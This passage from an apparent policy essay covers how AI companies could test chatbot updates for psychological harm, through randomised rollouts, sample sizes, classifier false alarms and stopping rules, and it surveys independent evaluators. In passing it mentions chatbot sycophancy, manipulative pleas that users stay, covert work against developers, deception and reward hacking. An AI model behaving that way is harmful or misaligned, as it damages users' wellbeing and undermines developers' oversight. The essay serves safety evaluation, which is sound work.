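Someone then has to grade the replies, and experts disagree about which ones are good. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) describes an experiment in which three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented users. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most. Through interviews, the researchers traced the disagreement to the psychiatrists' training and clinical approach, so adding more experts wouldn't remove it. When they polled over 100 psychiatrists at a conference, the answers were again almost evenly split.

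Averaging psychiatrists' scores can favor a reply that none of them recommends. Suppose one psychiatrist wants a chatbot to refer a suicidal user to a crisis line at once, and another wants it to keep talking. The first gives an immediate referral 9 out of 10 and a reply that explores the user's feelings 2. The second gives the referral 2 and the exploratory reply 9. Both give a vague reply 6. The vague reply has the highest average, 6 compared with 5.5 for each of the others, so a company that trained its chatbot on the averages would teach it to reply vaguely.

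A release decision, though, doesn't require the psychiatrists to agree on what is safe. Each could compare replies from the old and new versions without knowing which is which. If all three prefer the old version despite their different approaches, the company has a strong warning. If they split, the company should report the split and proceed more carefully.

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, avoid the question of whether a reply is good by counting specific behaviours. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, built software that looks for eight of them in a chatbot's replies:

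- claiming to be conscious
- claiming a human past, such as a childhood
- claiming to have a body
- claiming to feel emotions
- asking the user to stay or return because the chatbot needs them
- presenting itself as better than human company, or a substitute for it
- promising to take the user's side whatever the evidence
- helping to spy on someone or expose their private information.

The best detector uses a classifier that needs little compute to pick out suspicious replies, then a language model to check them. It counts a behaviour only if both agree. On replies that a person had labelled, 86% of its detections were correct and it found 76% of the instances, averaged over the eight behaviours. In a sample of everyday conversations, the classifier cut the language model's work by 97%, which makes it practical to screen a very large number of chats.

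Akpinar and colleagues also ran the detector on 705 conversations from a study of delusions. When the chatbot had just told a user that it needed them, it was about seven times as likely as usual to say so again in its next reply. This supports counting runs of such replies, since a single affectionate sentence may be harmless.

But nobody has shown that chatbots with more of these behaviours make more people ill. Akpinar and colleagues chose the eight partly because software can recognise them in a single reply. The list would miss much of the GPT-4o update's sycophancy, because a chatbot can agree with everything a user writes without promising to agree. The count also depends heavily on the detector. The four detectors flagged between 0.4% and 3.8% of replies in everyday conversations, so the measure is better for comparing two versions with the same detector than for setting an absolute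 pass mark.

If the new version does clearly worse than the old one in these tests, the company should send it back for more training. If it does as well or better, that justifies only a small release, because tests with simulated users can't measure effects on real people's lives, such as whether they see their friends less. Good results also mean less once developers have trained a model on the test questions, so some scenarios should be kept secret from them.

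### Giving the new version to a random share of users

Because chance decides who gets the new version and who keeps the old one, loneliness can't confound the comparison. The problem is size. If *p*₁ is the old rate of some sign of harm and *p*₂ the new one, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

users. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally safe, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For a rise in signs of psychosis from 0.07% to 0.08%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0015 / 0.0001², or about 1.2 million users per group.

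No laboratory trial is nearly this large, but two groups of 1.2 million people are less than 0.3% of the users of a service with 900 million weekly users. Detecting a larger effect takes far fewer people. A doubling from 0.07% to 0.14% would show up with about 34,000 per group.

The company can also expose fewer people by using a larger comparison group, since almost everyone still has the old version. About 630,000 people on the new version would then be enough. If the new version raises the rate to 0.08%, about 63 more of them would show signs of psychosis in a given week, compared with 90,000 more people after a full release.

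Surveys of milder harm are easier still, because every answer adds some information. With about 39,000 replies per group, a survey could detect a difference in loneliness of 0.02 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues could only rule out average effects on emotional health larger than 0.05 standard deviations. But if only one user in ten replies, the company has to ask 390,000 in each group, and the people who have withdrawn most may be the least likely to reply.

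Companies normally test updates without asking users individually, but they should ask for consent when testing for psychological harm. A company that runs such a test suspects that some people may be harmed, and they should know they are taking part. This is true even though one could argue that consent is unnecessary because the usual alternative is to give everyone the same version at once. Asking wouldn't make the test impossible, since the company would have 45 million volunteers if 5% of 900 million users agreed.

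Morrin and colleagues suggest recruiting people who agree to donate their transcripts and, ideally, link them to their health records. In supervised experiments, researchers could then vary how sycophantic a chatbot is, or how it ends a conversation, and observe the effects on users. Volunteers may be more resilient than other users, so the results may not apply to everyone. The company could exclude children and people in crisis at first, but then it would learn nothing about the users it has most reason to worry about.

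### When most alerts are wrong

The sample-size calculation assumes that the company can tell who has symptoms. In practice it would use a classifier, which produces false positives like those in OpenAI's estimates. Suppose a very good one detects 90% of users with signs of psychosis (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of everyone else (its specificity). At a rate of 0.07%, a million users look like this:

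| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| No signs | 999 | 998,301 | 999,300 |
| Total | 1,629 | 998,371 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 1,629 alerts, or 39%, are right.

False alerts are manageable when estimating rates, because the company knows roughly how many to expect and can subtract them. They do make a rise harder to distinguish from chance. When the true rate rises from 0.07% to 0.08%, the share of users flagged rises from about 0.163% to 0.172%. To detect that rise, each group needs about 3.2 million users instead of 1.2 million, which a large service can still supply.

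Classifier errors are more serious if they are more common on one version than on the other. A warmer chatbot may encourage people to write more openly about strange experiences, which could trigger alerts for people who are well. If specificity fell from 99.9% to 99.89% with the new version, there would be 100 more false alerts per million users, while the real increase the company is looking for would add only 90 correct ones. Clinicians should therefore check a sample of alerts from both groups without knowing which version each person used.

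Using the classifier to intervene with individual users raises the problem of false alarms. Across 900 million users, it would flag nearly 1.5 million people a week, about 900,000 of whom would have no signs of psychosis. A false alarm does little damage if it only makes the chatbot more careful about confirming a user's suspicions. But suspending accounts or contacting families would seriously intrude on those 900,000 people. A person would need to check each alert before either step, which would take about 6,000 full-time reviewers at ten minutes per alert.

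Published tests of such monitors are too small to show whether they are this accurate. In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke tested an outside monitor for therapy chatbots on 100 conversations that clinicians had invented. Its specificity was high for all eight kinds of risk, but its sensitivity ranged from 100% down to 55%, so it missed nearly half the cases of one kind. Even a monitor that makes no false alerts in 100 safe conversations could still make them in up to about 3% of safe conversations overall. At that rate, only about 2% of its alerts for psychosis would be right.

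### Fixing the stopping rule in advance

A company that checks the results every few days and stops the release when they look bad enough raises its risk of stopping a version that is no worse than the old one. If it checks five times and applies the usual 5% standard each time, that risk is about 14%. It can bring the risk back to 5% by stopping only when a check shows a difference that chance would produce less than about 1.6% of the time.

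A 14% chance of a false alarm may be acceptable in a safety test, because a false alarm only delays an update. Releasing a version early because no harm has appeared is riskier, since dependence may take months to develop. A sensible rule would let the company stop the test early if it finds harm, but otherwise require it to run the full test. But if the company stops after two weeks, it will know less about how large the harm is and which users it affects, so it may not know what to fix.

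The rule also has to cover inconclusive results. Suppose each group has 1.2 million users and the company finds exactly the same rate of symptoms in both. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.007 to +0.007 percentage points, so the new version could be affecting another 60,000 people a week. "No significant difference" is therefore a poor standard, and a small trial could meet it easily. The company should instead require the top of the interval to be below its limit. With a limit of 0.01 points, an observed difference of zero would pass, but with a difference of 0.004 the company would have to continue the trial.

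### Block, restrict or release?

Drug regulators have often had to choose between restricting a product already in wide use and waiting for better evidence. When a chatbot's effects are uncertain, the company can also give it to a few people and learn from them.

Suppose early results suggest a 30% chance that an update raises the share of users showing signs of psychosis from 0.07% to 0.08%, which would affect 90,000 more people each week after a full release. Suppose also that the update's benefits, such as better answers to medical questions, are worth as much each week as preventing 20,000 such cases. An eight-week comparison will establish whether the update causes the increase. The table counts harms and benefits in person-weeks of symptoms.

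| Response | Expected harm in eight weeks | Benefit lost in eight weeks | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the update | 0 | 160,000 | None from real users |
| Restrict it to a random 1% | 2,200 | 158,400 | A reliable comparison |
| Release it to 99%, with a duty to study the effects | 213,800 | 1,600 | The same comparison, if the other 1% keep the old version |

Blocking the update and restricting it lead to almost the same losses over the eight weeks, but only restricting it shows whether it is harmful. If the update is harmless, which is 70% likely, everyone can have it from the ninth week. Releasing it widely does the most damage in this example. Wide release would be the best choice if the probability of harm were below about 22%, because people would then lose more by waiting.

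These results depend on invented numbers, of which the value assigned to the benefits is the most debatable. Blocking makes more sense when the possible harm is so severe that giving the product to even 1% of users would be wrong, or when eight weeks would be too short to detect the harm. A duty to study is worth little if the company gives the update to everyone, because it then has no comparison group.

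A company might prefer to restrict an update to adults with no sign of a mental health problem. This would reduce harm during the trial more than choosing users at random would. But the company would learn less about vulnerable users, so the restricted trial should come before the random release rather than replace it.

### Watching after the full release

Some harms will appear only after the trial ends. To find them, the company could leave 1% of its users (still 9 million people) on the old version for a year and compare their survey answers with everyone else's. If the two groups' answers diverged, the company could withdraw or change the new version.

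Companies replace their models too often to hold back a whole version from some users for a long test, but they could hold back a feature. One group of users might get a less warm assistant, or one with a shorter memory, through every update. The company could then compare them with other users to see what a year of added warmth or memory does to people.

Another difficulty is that if a chatbot makes someone so ill that they stop using it, their symptoms disappear from the company's weekly count. In the trial with 1.2 million people per group, a harmful version would cause 120 extra cases in a given week. If half of those 120 people had already stopped using the chatbot, the company would see only 60. It therefore needs surveys or health records from outside the app to follow everyone it assigned to a version, including those who no longer use the chatbot.

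### Who decides when engagement rises

A version that makes people dependent will probably also make them use the chatbot more. Within days, the company's growth figures will look good while the evidence of harm is still uncertain. OpenAI faced a mild form of this conflict in April 2025 and gave more weight to the figures.

Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* argues that companies have to act on emerging evidence before it is conclusive, even when this "poses challenges to core business metrics". The organisation, which brings together AI companies, researchers and campaigners, also doubts that companies' internal checks can replace independent ones. In March it held a workshop at OpenAI's office with Anthropic, Meta and mental health groups, which concentrated on suicide and self-harm, partly because people largely agree about the stakes. This is a reasonable place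 to start, but it leaves for later the problem of dependence, where engagement and safety conflict most directly.

Fixing the rule in advance makes managers less tempted to loosen the limit, because they agree to it before they know what they will have to give up. The rule should also not count extra use as a benefit, because Kirk and colleagues found that people can keep wanting a chatbot while enjoying it less and less.

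In large drug trials, an independent committee often reviews the results while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it. A chatbot company could appoint a similar committee of clinicians and statisticians to apply the rule, let it see results for both versions, and promise not to expand a release without its approval. But the company could choose friendly members or abolish the committee. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself, because he expects technology companies to pursue profit. A law could prevent a company from dismissing the committee, but legislators would first have to decide that dependence warrants a law.

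### What outside assessors examine

AI companies began giving outsiders much deeper access in late 2026, so the people who could check a release test may already have access, though so far they have mostly worked on other things.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes Accenture's work as attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

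METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That reason would hardly apply to a study of users, because a rival can't use the rate of depression among Claude's users to build a better model. But a company might still want to hide that rate, since people could use it in lawsuits against the company.

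OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, whose assignments Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Among them, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models to help monitor their training.

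The fourth assignment comes closest to examining user harm. For six weeks from early December, the nonprofit Transluce will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored during training. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it may also run some of its own tests on the models it can access. Transluce could look at how the models treat vulnerable users, since its other research covers child safety and manipulation.

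But Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a release test has to examine models before they are released. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee could act on a problem that the public can't see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of employee-level access, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable.

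### Proposals to slow AI down

The proposals for pacing AI development are mainly about capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among AI's risks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei again uses cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control as examples of what careful development can prevent.

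Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their plan would require companies to have safeguards before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Their reasons could easily cover users' psychology. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for preserving "individual agency", and a person who can no longer make small decisions without a chatbot has partly lost that agency.

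A limit on capability is still the wrong tool for that loss, because even a weak model can flatter its users or feed their paranoia. Slower development would help indirectly, because a company that isn't racing to release its next model can more easily spare eight weeks for a trial. Of Amodei's principles, required risk assessments would be the easiest to extend to users' mental health. Legislators would only have to add psychological harm to the risks that companies must assess and specify what result would stop a release.
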